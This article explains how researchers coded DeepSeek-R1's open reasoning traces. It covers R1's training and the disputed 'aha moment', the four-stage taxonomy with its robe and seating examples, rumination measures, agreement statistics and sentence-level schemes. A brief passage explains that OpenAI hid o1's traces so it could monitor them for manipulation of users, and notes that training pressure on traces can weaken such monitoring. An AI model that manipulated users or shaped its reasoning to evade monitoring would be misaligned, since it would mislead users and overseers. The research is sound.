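# Taxonomies of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning built from its open traces

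## How DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became open to study, and what it means to code it

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, a large language model trained to write out extended reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives an average trace length of 8,793 tokens (words or pieces of words) for problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, and more than 18,000 for the hardest of them. R1 was the first highly capable model of this kind whose full trace anyone could read. Researchers soon began dividing traces into parts and naming each part, as psychologists had long done with transcripts of people solving problems aloud.

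Ordinary language models also usually produce intermediate steps when a user adds "think step by step" to a question, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting, but they seldom revisit those steps. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared R1 with GPT-4o, a conventional model from OpenAI, on a simple mathematics problem. GPT-4o followed one approach to its answer without checking it, while R1 tried several approaches in its trace and repeatedly checked the result.

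### Hidden traces and open ones

OpenAI had introduced its own reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, while GPT-4o averaged 12%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives the company's reasons for hiding o1's raw reasoning trace from users. OpenAI hoped to monitor traces for signs of problems such as manipulation of the user, and believed this would work only if the traces were not trained to comply with policies or please readers. It did not want to show users traces that had not been trained this way. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Users instead saw a summary written by a model, which is of little use for studying the structure of reasoning because it omits the repetitions and false starts that such a study counts.

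DeepSeek (2025), by contrast, released R1's code and weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) under the permissive MIT licence, together with a technical report and six smaller models, and allowed anyone to train other models on R1's output. The open weights matter almost as much for this research as the open traces, because researchers with the weights can cut a trace short, edit it and let the model continue, or record activity inside the network. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with samples of the training data. DeepSeek did not publish the full data, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

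### R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek disclosed that it shaped R1's text at several points in training, which affects how to read the traces. The table lists the models in order, with the share of AIME 2024 problems each solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Starting point | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% |
| R1 Dev1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Supervised training on thousands of edited traces | 59.0% |
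| R1 Dev2 | R1 Dev1 | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
| R1 Dev3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base again | Supervised training on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| R1 | R1 Dev3 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general prompts | 79.8% |

DeepSeek-V3-Base is a model of 671 billion parameters that had learned only to continue text from web pages and e-books. R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of R1, went straight from there to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For each question it wrote 16 responses. Fixed rules gave credit for a correct final answer and, with equal weight, for placing the reasoning between a pair of tags. Nothing scored the content of the reasoning. Each response then received an "advantage":

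advantage = (reward of this response − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training made responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 responses are right and all 16 use the tags properly, each right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

That number applies to the whole response, including its detours. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, points out that dead ends on the way to a correct answer earn the same reward as useful steps. He therefore finds it strange to suppose that the model "learned something about the process", and he doubts that the written steps show how it arrives at its answer. His argument establishes that the reward guarantees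 nothing about individual steps, but experiments are needed to determine whether the steps still help the model reach its answer.

Under this training, R1-Zero's responses grew longer and it began to revisit its earlier steps. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek give the example of an intermediate version solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. Partway through the algebra, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. They also counted ten words that they took as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that the count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. They present these changes as sophisticated behaviour that developed without anyone teaching it.

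There are reasons to discount the claim. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the permitted length of a response, and responses soon became much longer, so some of the extra "waits" may come from the extra text. A more serious objection is that the base model already wrote such words. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found "Aha" and "wait" in DeepSeek-V3-Base's responses to 500 questions from the MATH benchmark, before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote such passages more often, but more self-reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) lists further studies that found self-correction in base models. It also faults a report that self-verification emerged at the trillion-parameter scale for omitting how often the base model already wrote the marker words. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's pre-training data contained a significant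 volume of reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning evidently amplified the habit but probably did not create it.

Findings also depend a good deal on how an aha moment is defined. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a much stricter test than a word count. The test sets conditions that counting "wait" cannot establish, including that earlier checkpoints of the model failed on the problem, that the trace changes strategy partway through, and that the change is associated with a higher chance of a correct answer, by more than a set margin.

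### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 differently. It gathered thousands of prompts, sampled several R1-Zero traces for each, and kept those that were readable and ended in the right answer. Human annotators rewrote traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model then produced more rewrites using theirs as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also favoured traces that begin by working out what the problem asks and then reason in detail, with reflection and verification along the way, all in the first person. R1 more often writes "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun. DeepSeek says it made these choices mainly for the product, because users find such text more engaging.

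Supervised training on these edited traces, which teaches a model to reproduce given examples, at first lowered accuracy to 59.0%. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the dataset. A round of reinforcement learning, with an added reward for the proportion of words in the target language, then recovered most of the lost accuracy.

DeepSeek then sampled several responses to each prompt from the resulting model, kept only correct ones, and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added some 200,000 others on tasks such as writing and translation. Training on the combined set started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so R1's reasoning style comes more from the selected texts than from continuous trial and error. In the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in a final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek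 added rewards from models that judge helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness model scored only the closing summary, but the harmlessness model scored the trace as well. OpenAI had said that a trace must be free of this kind of pressure if it is to be used for monitoring.

In one mathematics example that DeepSeek published from the 800,000 R1 learned to imitate, the trace opens with a restatement of the question. A derivation follows, then the line "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps" and a numbered review of five steps. The trace includes one more announced check before the conclusion. When coders find R1 restating problems at the outset and re-checking its results, they are therefore seeing, at least in part, what DeepSeek selected for. Marjanović and colleagues warn that R1's human-like patterns may owe much to data curation, and DeepSeek writes more bluntly that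 the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". Scientific American reports that the company toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions in response to comments from *Nature*'s reviewers.

A human-sounding pattern in R1's traces does not show that R1 developed it on its own. R1-Zero's traces are better evidence because nobody rewrote them, though its base model had been trained on plenty of human reasoning. R1-Zero also scored less than two points below R1 on AIME, which suggests that R1's conversational manner contributes little to getting answers right. Even more caution is needed with the six smaller models, which are distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate a larger model's output. DeepSeek trained them on the same 800,000 examples and used no reinforcement learning.

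### Think-aloud protocols and coding schemes

The method for analysing such text comes from psychology. In a think-aloud study, a participant says whatever comes to mind while solving a problem. The researcher records and transcribes the speech, divides the transcript (the "protocol") into segments, and labels each segment by what the person seems to be doing. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built models of human problem solving from such protocols. Simon and Anders Ericsson later wrote that they considered the reports trustworthy if participants voiced their thoughts as they occurred, without explaining or justifying them, because having to explain can change how a person works. Even then, speech leaves out much of the thinking that is quick or automatic.

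A trace resembles a think-aloud protocol that is already transcribed. But unlike participants in a think-aloud study, DeepSeek-R1 had already been trained on thousands of edited transcripts. Each new token in a trace also depends on the text before it, so the writing can be part of the computation, whereas Ericsson and Simon treated speech as a by-product of thought.

A coding scheme is a set of labels with rules for dividing a trace into units and labelling each unit. To specify one, researchers must decide what counts as a unit, which labels to use, who assigns them, and how to check that they are assigned consistently.

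The unit coded may be a paragraph, a sentence or a clause. Coded as a single passage, the five-step review in DeepSeek's published example is one act of verification. Coded by sentence, it becomes an announcement, several restated results and a verdict ("Yeah, that seems to check out"). Coding by clause splits even a single inference into premise and conclusion. Smaller units catch more detail but give the coder less context. They also change the totals, since one long check adds more to the count of verification when sentences are counted than when passages are. R1's own line breaks are not a neutral way to divide the text. Marjanović and colleagues found that they do not consistently match separate steps of thought, and DeepSeek had also filtered out long paragraphs.

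Researchers can fix labels in advance or derive them from the data. Those who fix them usually take them from a theory of human problem solving, which makes it easy to compare R1 with people but forces every stretch of text into a category designed for human reasoning. Others read the traces and group what recurs. Their labels fit those traces well, largely because they came from them, so showing that the labels hold more widely requires new traces or another model. In practice, researchers mix the two approaches. Marjanović and colleagues derived their four stages by inspecting R1's traces, but they used stages that psychologists describe in people to motivate the breakdown.

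The coder may be a person, a program or an annotator model, which is a language model that assigns labels in place of a human. Marjanović and colleagues gave GPT-4o their rules and some human-labelled examples, then reviewed its output themselves. DeepSeek's tally of reflective words is also a coding scheme, a very simple one in which the unit is the word, the only label is "reflective", and the coder is a program. The program gives the same result every time, but its list includes "but" and "however", which also appear in many sentences that involve no reconsideration.

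### Measuring agreement

People and annotator models do not give the same result every time, so researchers have two or more coders label the same units independently and compare. The raw percentage of matches flatters them, since coders who labelled at random would match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 sentences into "verification" and "other". Each labels 20 sentences "verification", but only 10 of these are the same. They also agree that 70 sentences are "other", so their observed agreement is 80%. If each had assigned the same number of labels at random, they would both choose "verification" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both choose "other" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so chance agreement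 is 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If the labels were split evenly between the two categories, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. The correction matters most for rare labels, where coders can agree on nearly every sentence and still disagree about the few of interest.

Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction to any number of coders, can handle missing labels, and can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. Neither statistic measures whether a label fits, since two coders could agree that every "wait" in a trace is a reconsideration and both be wrong.

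## The four-stage taxonomy and the 400 traces behind it

Marjanović and colleagues released their coding scheme for R1's traces in April 2025, about three months after the model, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in January 2026. The scheme divides a trace into four stages.

| Stage | What R1 writes | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | A restatement of the problem, usually ending with what the answer must supply | "I need to find ..." |
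| Bloom cycle | A first full pass that breaks the problem into parts, works through them and reaches an interim answer | "First, I should ..." |
| Reconstruction cycle | A later pass that reconsiders something in the bloom cycle and may or may not reach a new answer | "Wait", "Alternatively", "Is there another way to interpret this?" |
| Final decision | A statement of confidence and the final answer | "I think I'm confident now ..." |

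The number of reconstruction cycles varies and can be zero. R1 may end a bloom or reconstruction cycle with a comment on its answer, such as "Hm, let me verify that ..." The taxonomy has no separate planning stage, because R1 starts carrying out a plan while still forming it, and no separate verification stage, because R1 checks its answers during the reconstruction cycles.

The team called this cycle "bloom" because it opens the problem out into parts, which usually makes it the longest cycle. The name is unrelated to the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) presents a different scheme, which takes its labels from his levels of learning (remember, understand, apply and so on).

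### The robe problem, stage by stage

To illustrate the stages, Marjanović and colleagues annotated R1's trace for a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. The answer is 2 + 1 = 3.

R1 begins by copying the question and writes that it is "not super confident with these kinds of problems". It identifies two kinds of fibre and ends the problem definition with "I need to find the total number of bolts needed for both."

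The bloom cycle starts at "Alright, so let me break it down." R1 starts with the blue fibre, then works out that "half that much" means half the amount of blue. It divides 2 by 2 to get one bolt of white and adds the two amounts. The interim answer is 3 bolts, which doesn't change in the rest of the trace.

R1 then goes over the problem three more times:

- "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here." It repeats the calculation with the same reading of the question, gets 3, and comments that this seems straightforward.
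- "But, hold on, let me think again." It looks for another interpretation, quotes the question again, finds nothing new and gets 3.
- "Alternatively", it asks whether the white fibre could be half of the total. On that reading there would be as much white fibre as blue, and the robe would take four bolts. R1 rejects the idea because the sentence structure does not support it, without working out the result.

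The final decision begins with "I think I'm confident now" and gives the answer as 3.

Even in this short trace, the boundary between the bloom cycle and the first reconstruction cycle is uncertain. "Wait" typically opens a reconstruction cycle, but the rules also allow the bloom cycle to end with a check of its own answer. A coder could therefore include the first re-check in the bloom cycle and count two reconstruction cycles, or treat it as a reconstruction cycle and count three.

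The trace also shows why Marjanović and colleagues distrust R1's statements of confidence. R1 calls its result straightforward and immediately questions it again. They conclude from reading traces like this one that such remarks are a poor indicator of whether R1 is about to stop. They did not measure this, although their annotation included a tag for expressions of confidence that they could have used for a count.

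### How GPT-4o tagged the traces

The team had GPT-4o apply the scheme to 400 traces, 100 from each of four tasks. The problems for the mathematics task came from GSM8K, the 2024 AIME and MATH-500, a set of 500 questions from the MATH benchmark.

*Context faithfulness* tests how R1 handles a correct, false or irrelevant passage supplied with a question. One passage contains the false claim that veins carry blood away from the heart. In its trace, R1 recognises the error but reasons that the question is about the given text, and it answers "away".

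*Psycholinguistic stimuli* are sentences that people find hard to process. They include garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which lead readers into a wrong analysis that they then have to undo.

*Harmful question-answering* tests whether R1 gives dangerous information to a user who asks for it.

The stage results therefore rest on 400 traces. The same paper reports on thousands of other R1 traces, including 1,500 for AIME problems and 4,800 for multiplication, but it uses those to study length and accuracy and does not divide them into stages. Marjanović and colleagues give the cost of querying R1 as one reason for their small samples. They acknowledge that sample size could affect the statistical significance of their findings, but expect no major qualitative differences with larger samples. They do not report how many traces they read to derive the stages,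 or whether any of those are among the 400.

They gave GPT-4o descriptions of the four stages and told it to tag each one without changing the text. Within the stages, it also had to tag words that express reconsideration or confidence in an answer. They told it that the stage may change within a paragraph. GPT-4o therefore had to decide both where to cut the trace and what to call each piece, whereas a coder who labels ready-made sentences only decides what to call them.

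Each prompt to GPT-4o included three traces that the researchers had tagged by hand. At least one came from the same task as the trace being tagged, and at least one came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. GPT-4o therefore had a word problem as an example even when tagging R1's responses to requests for dangerous information.

The researchers reviewed the tagged traces but don't report how often they had to correct GPT-4o or give a figure for agreement between coders. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a later scheme, does give one. Pairs of human annotators independently coded 31 traces and reached a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8.

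The paper describes the exercise as a validation of the taxonomy, which is too strong, because GPT-4o had tags for the four stages and no way to record that a trace did not fit them. The tagging can measure the stages, assuming the division is sensible.

### How long the stages last

Marjanović and colleagues measure the time R1 spends in a stage by the number of tokens it writes there. Problem definition and the final decision each take about the same time in all four tasks, but total length varies greatly. R1 writes most for mathematics and confusing sentences, and less for context faithfulness and harmful questions. Most of the difference comes from the reconstruction cycles, in which R1 goes back over the problem.

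The bloom cycle is usually the longest single cycle, although a trace's reconstruction cycles can easily be longer in total. In mathematics, where traces have the most cycles, later cycles tend to be shorter, but the decline is uneven. Long reconstruction cycles are most common directly after the bloom cycle and reappear from time to time.

The paper puts the interval at roughly five cycles but notes that it varies widely between questions and datasets. There is little reason to see a rhythm here. The plot of average cycle length in mathematics extends to about 50 cycles, and only the longest of the 100 traces contribute to its right-hand side, so a single long cycle in one of them could produce a visible peak.

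The bloom cycle is longest in every task except context faithfulness. Marjanović and colleagues attribute this exception to passages that are irrelevant to the question. Given such a passage, R1 reaches a first answer quickly, then deliberates at length about what the user wants. Their response-length figures fit this explanation. Over 100 questions, R1's responses averaged 199 tokens with a correct passage, 219 with a false one and 1,311 with an irrelevant one.

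In one example, the question is where to cross the Arctic Circle in Norway, and the passage describes fjords, Vikings and cultural festivals. R1 recalls the answer, the visitor centre near the Saltfjellet mountains, but notes that the passage does not mention it and considers whether the instructions allow it to give that answer anyway. The taxonomy classes this deliberation as reconstruction, along with re-checking a sum or trying a new proof, so a large amount of reconstruction can reflect different kinds of difficulty.

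### Re-bloom, rumination and abandonment

Marjanović and colleagues distinguish three kinds of behaviour within the reconstruction cycles. In a re-bloom, R1 breaks the problem down in a new way and follows it through to a result, so the cycle is long. In rumination, it briefly returns to an idea it has already examined. In abandonment, it starts on a new idea and soon drops it.

They illustrate all three with R1's trace for a problem from MATH-500. In how many ways can eight people sit at a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together? Seatings that differ only by rotation count as the same.

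The simplest solution treats the three friends as one block. The block and the other five people make six units, which can go around a table in 5! = 120 ways. The friends can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block, so the answer is 120 × 6 = 720. R1 reaches this solution in its bloom cycle and then writes, "But is that all?"

In cycle 2, which the researchers label a re-bloom, R1 tries another method. It fixes Pierre's seat, so rotations no longer matter, and arranges everyone else around him, which gives 2 × 5! = 240. The method is sound, but R1 has counted only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. He can also sit at either end, which adds 480 and brings the total back to 720. R1 flags the conflict between 240 and its earlier answer as a question to resolve.

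In cycle 13, R1 tries fixing different people's seats, gets 240 again, and again leaves open which answer is correct. The researchers label this cycle rumination. In cycle 18, an abandonment, R1 writes that the formula might be (n − 1)!/n times "something", then immediately "Wait, perhaps not." In cycle 20, a second re-bloom, it works through the case of Pierre and his two neighbours and gets 480, a third answer.

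The re-bloom label on cycle 20 is questionable. A re-bloom is supposed to follow a new way of breaking the problem down, but cycle 20 begins by fixing Pierre's position, exactly as cycle 2 did. It differs from the rumination in cycle 13 in being longer and ending in a different number. The three categories combine whether the idea is new, whether R1 follows it to a result, and how long the cycle is. These properties need not go together. The scheme has no obvious place for a long, careful re-check of an old method, or for a new method that gives an answer in two lines.

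The robe trace raises a similar difficulty. Marjanović and colleagues describe its repeated reconsiderations as rumination, but in one of them R1 suggests for the first time that the white fibre might be half of the total, then quickly drops the idea. By their own definitions, that is closer to an abandonment.

The annotation prompt has a single tag for all reconstruction cycles, so GPT-4o did not have to distinguish the three kinds. The researchers identified them through their own reading and published no count of each. They say re-blooms are more frequent early in a trace, based largely on the lengths of the cycles and the observation that long cycles typically contain new approaches. Treating long cycles as re-blooms is a reasonable guess for most of them, and systematically coding approaches as new or old could test it.

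The distinction matters because repeating a calculation is useful only if the repetition can expose a mistake. Researchers often improve a model's accuracy through self-consistency, which means sampling several separate solutions to a problem and taking the most common answer. This works when the solutions vary enough that they do not all go wrong in the same way. Marjanović and colleagues consider whether R1's cycles have the same effect within a single trace, and point out that rumination produces near-copies instead of varied attempts.

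In the seating problem, for example, the cycles described above give 720 once, 240 twice and 480 once. 240 would win a vote among them, but only because cycle 13 repeats the error of cycle 2. R1 may not use anything like a vote, though. The researchers say it is unclear how R1 chooses between conflicting results, or what determines how many cycles it goes through.

Rumination can also occur when there is no conflict to resolve. In another GSM8K problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. The total is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes, which R1 has worked out by the end of its bloom cycle. It then checks whether Carla could resume the download where it stopped, and finds that the problem has her start over. Over the next several cycles it returns to this point, with a two-cycle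 digression about a typo in the question, and keeps getting 160.

### Two measures of rumination

To measure how common rumination is, Marjanović and colleagues define the rumination rate as the frequency of redundant reconsiderations in a trace. They estimate it from repeated wording, mainly the proportion of repeated 5-grams (runs of five consecutive words). They chose five to capture close repetition of phrases and ignore common pairs of words.

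Take the text "so the total is 3 so the total is 3". It has ten words and therefore six 5-grams:

1. so the total is 3
2. the total is 3 so
3. total is 3 so the
4. is 3 so the total
5. 3 so the total is
6. so the total is 3

The last is a repeat of the first. One common way to turn this into a rate, which *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) sets out as a formula, is to subtract the share of distinct 5-grams from 1:

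repetition rate = 1 − (distinct 5-grams / all 5-grams) = 1 − 5/6 ≈ 17%

Another method is to count every 5-gram that occurs more than once, including its first occurrence. Two of the six then qualify, giving a rate of 33%. Marjanović and colleagues describe their measure only as "the proportion of repeated n-grams within a text", which fits either method. Comparisons within their paper are unaffected if they used one method throughout, but readers can't safely compare their percentages with those of another study.

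The second measure is lexical entropy, which is high when a text spreads its words evenly over a large vocabulary and low when it keeps using the same few. If a text has N words in total and a given word makes up a share p of them, then:

normalised entropy = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ N

The sum runs over the different words in the text. In the example, each of the five words makes up a fifth of the text. The entropy is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32, and dividing it by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 gives 0.70. Ten different words would have scored 1. Writing the phrase four times instead of twice would lower the score to 0.54.

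On harder mathematics problems, R1's traces have more 5-gram repetition and lower normalised entropy. Marjanović and colleagues take this as a sign that R1 ruminates more when the problem is more complex. But R1 also writes longer traces for harder problems, and length alone raises repetition and lowers normalised entropy, because any given phrase is more likely to have occurred before in a longer text.

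Dividing by log₂ N only partly corrects for length. If R1's text had a constant mix of words with an entropy of 8 bits, the normalised score would be about 0.80 for 1,000 words and 0.60 for 10,000, even though the longer text would be no more repetitive from page to page. A fair test would compare stretches of equal length from easy and hard problems.

Length cannot be the whole explanation, however. Repetition differed greatly across the four tasks but did not follow either total length or the time spent on reconstruction. A task could involve a lot of reconstruction without much repeated wording. Four tasks provide only modest evidence, but the comparison suggests that the amount of reconsideration in a trace is distinct from the amount of repetition.

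Neither measure directly identifies redundant thoughts. In the robe trace, R1 quotes the sentence about the two fibres in full, then quotes it again when it looks for another interpretation. Returning to the exact wording is a sensible way to check a reading, but because the sentence has 14 words, the second quotation adds ten repeated 5-grams. R1 also states the same result as "2 + 1 is indeed 3" in one cycle and "Total is 3" in the next, and these phrases share no 5-gram. The measures would detect a trace stuck in a loop, but they are at best a rough indication of redundancy in ordinary re-checking.

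### How much of the structure comes from the prompt

The first finding Marjanović and colleagues list is that R1's traces follow a "consistent" structure. R1 defines the problem, reaches an interim solution, and then explores or verifies that solution several times before finishing. The annotation prompt in their appendix makes part of this result inevitable, because it includes the rule "There is only one Definition step" and the same rule for the bloom cycle and the final decision. Only reconstruction cycles, which the prompt calls reconsideration steps, may occur more than once.

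An annotator model that follows these instructions will find one definition, one bloom cycle and one final decision in any trace. In the robe example, R1 rereads and restates the question well after the bloom cycle. A coder with different rules might call this a second problem definition and conclude that R1 moves back and forth between defining a problem and solving it, but the prompt's rules make the restatement part of a reconstruction cycle. Similarly, the re-blooms in the seating problem break the problem down and reach an answer, as a bloom cycle does, and count as reconstruction only because a bloom cycle has already taken place.

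The prompt also affects the length of the bloom cycle, because it requires the bloom cycle to reach an answer but allows a reconstruction cycle to end without one. Suppose R1 tries three approaches that fail and then a fourth that works. At the beginning of a trace, all four attempts have to go into the bloom cycle, because R1 has no answer until the fourth. Later in the trace, the same four attempts could count as four separate cycles. The bloom cycle would then be the longest even if R1 worked the same way throughout. The rule does not guarantee that the bloom cycle will be the longest, as the context-faithfulness traces show, but it probably contributes to this result on hard problems.

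It can also be hard to tell when R1 has given an answer. In one AIME trace from the paper, R1 never finds a workable approach to a problem about circles in a triangle. It suggests 35 and calls it too simple, offers 54 as a guess, returns to 35, and finally settles on 541, which it also calls a guess. A coder has to decide which of these numbers, if any, is the interim answer that ends the bloom cycle.

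The annotation prompt does not set the length of the problem definition or the final decision, so their similar length across tasks is an observation about R1, not a result of the instructions. The same is true of the number of reconstruction cycles, which ranges from none to dozens, and of the finding that tasks differ mainly in how much reconstruction they involve. These results still depend on where GPT-4o placed the boundaries between stages.

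Marjanović and colleagues wrote the taxonomy's rules after reading traces, and presumably allowed only one problem definition because they had usually seen only one. That fits DeepSeek's training, which favoured examples that begin by working out what the problem asks. It is also unsurprising for a solution to begin with the question and end with the answer. The more distinctive claim is that R1 keeps reconsidering after it has an answer. The prompt does not force this result, because it allows a trace to have no reconstruction cycles. When the researchers later looked at OpenAI's gpt-oss, they found traces without such cycles.

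Some of R1's traces don't follow the pattern at all. When asked who the president of the United States is, with no passage to consult, R1 answered without any reasoning steps. In a test that hid one fact in a very long document, R1 began to restate the question, switched mid-sentence to a Chinese tutorial on computer programming, and never finished the trace, leaving it without a bloom cycle or a final decision. This test was not among the four tasks that GPT-4o tagged, so the 400 traces can't be used to estimate how often such breakdowns happen.

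Later work has treated the structure as better established than it is. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, describe the taxonomy as "validated" and use it in a tool that displays R1's traces as diagrams. They renamed the stages and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label the traces. They instructed it to make each phase a single unbroken run of steps, so all the reconstruction cycles became one phase. They explain their four-block display by saying that R1's traces "almost always follow a four part structure", but their instruction had helped to produce that structure.

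In their worked example, Betty is saving for a $100 wallet. She has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice that, so she needs $5 more. Gemini put the calculation of the first three amounts ($50, $15 and $30) into the problem definition. The prompt that Marjanović and colleagues used excludes reasoning towards a solution from the definition, so those lines would have gone into the bloom cycle. Both procedures give the same sequence of stages, but the lengths of the first two would differ.

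## Sentence-level schemes: problem-solving episodes, four behaviours and graphs of steps

The four-stage taxonomy gives one label to a whole reconstruction cycle, which can run to dozens of sentences. In the first re-check of the robe problem, R1 expresses a doubt, repeats the calculation and comments on the result. A scheme that labels each sentence or clause can separate these three steps. It can also identify a check that R1 makes before it has any answer, which the four-stage taxonomy would count as part of the bloom cycle. Smaller units also allow better statistics, since a trace may have hundreds of sentences but has only one bloom cycle.

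Researchers at the University of Maryland took their sentence labels from a theory of how people solve mathematics problems. A group led from Stanford University counted four behaviours, and another group at the University of Illinois recorded how each step relates to earlier ones.

### Schoenfeld's episodes

In 1985 the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld published a theory that draws on hundreds of hours of recordings of people solving unfamiliar problems aloud. He divided each session into episodes, stretches in which the solver does one of six things: read the problem, analyse it, plan, implement a plan, explore or verify. A seventh kind of episode, monitoring, came later and covers moments when solvers take stock of their progress. Schoenfeld wanted to know how people manage a solution, including when they commit to a plan and when they check it. He concluded that these decisions matter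 at least as much to expert performance as knowledge of mathematics.

*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was the first attempt to apply the theory to R1. The researchers collected R1's responses to 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, and coded 38 of them by hand, two for each of the 19 skills in the question bank. The 38 responses contain 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences, or about 81 sentences per response.

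The episodes can nest inside one another. When R1 checks an answer, it may first plan how to check it, so the same sentence can be both planning and verification. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore labelled both the paragraphs and the sentences in every response. A paragraph is General if it works directly on the problem, Explore if it leaves the main solution to look into a possibility, or Verify if it checks a result. Each sentence has one of the seven episode labels, so a Plan sentence can appear in a Verify paragraph.

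They also tabulated which sentence labels tend to follow which. Apart from runs of the same label, the most likely transitions were from Read to Analyze, from Plan to Implement and from Explore to Analyze. They describe this as strong alignment with human behaviour, but they did not code any human solutions for comparison. The transition from Plan to Implement follows almost directly from the definitions, because Plan is the label for announcing a step and Implement is the label for carrying one out.

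### ThinkARM and R1's profile

Three months later, several of the same researchers applied the theory on a much larger scale in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025). Their framework, ThinkARM, drops the paragraph labels and adds an eighth sentence label, Answer. Schoenfeld did not need this label, but language models learn to give a final answer in a set format, and the label shows when a model commits to that answer.

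The team chose 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, to cover its different subjects. Fifteen models attempted each problem, producing 1,500 responses and 410,991 sentences. For seven of the models, including R1, the text contains the full trace. The other eight write no trace or hide it, so the researchers had only their visible responses.

OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled all the sentences in batches. Each batch came with the problem, a guidebook and the preceding sentences with their labels, and the model had to give a reason for each label it chose. The researchers picked GPT-5 from four candidates because it agreed most closely with human labels on a test set of 7,067 sentences.

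The table gives the eight labels and the share of R1's tokens under each. The last column comes from a smaller run on 50 easier problems from GSM8K.

| Label | What the sentence does | Typical wording | R1, Omni-MATH | R1, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Repeats the question or its conditions | "The question asks ..." | 3.5% | 21.8% |
| Analyze | Recalls theory or draws a definite inference, without calculating | "According to ..." | 30.8% | 13.0% |
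| Plan | Announces the next step | "Next, we will ..." | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Implement | Calculates, substitutes values or lists cases | "Substituting x = 3 ..." | 36.4% | 29.7% |
| Explore | Suggests an idea without committing to it | "Maybe we can try ..." | 9.2% | 6.9% |
| Verify | Judges or checks a result or method | "Let me double-check ..." | 10.2% | 8.2% |
| Monitor | Marks a pause or hesitation, with no content of its own | "Hmm ...", "Wait." | 1.5% | 1.4% |
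| Answer | States an answer to the problem, final or provisional | "The answer is ..." | 2.9% | 14.9% |

The short definitions leave it unclear how to label many sentences, so the guidebook adds rules for particular cases. "Let's verify ..." is labelled Verify even though it also announces a next step. "Wait." is labelled Monitor when it stands alone, but "Wait, the problem says ..." is labelled Read. DeepSeek's tally of reflective words would have counted both sentences the same way.

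On the olympiad problems, R1's responses averaged 9,250 tokens, including the answer after the trace. Analyze and Implement make up two thirds of this text. It is uncertain which of the two is larger, because GPT-5 labelled Analyze sentences as Implement far more often than the reverse. On the easier problems, Read and Answer together rise from 6% to 37% of the text, mainly at the expense of Analyze. Even when a problem takes little work, R1 still has to take in the question and state an answer.

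ThinkARM labels each sentence by its own function, even when the sentence belongs to a longer check. In the robe trace, "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here" is clearly Verify, but the repeated calculation that follows could well be Implement, and any line that quotes the question again is Read. A reconstruction cycle can therefore consist mostly of sentences with labels other than Verify, so the 10% for Verify is compatible with the large amount of reconstruction in the model's mathematics traces.

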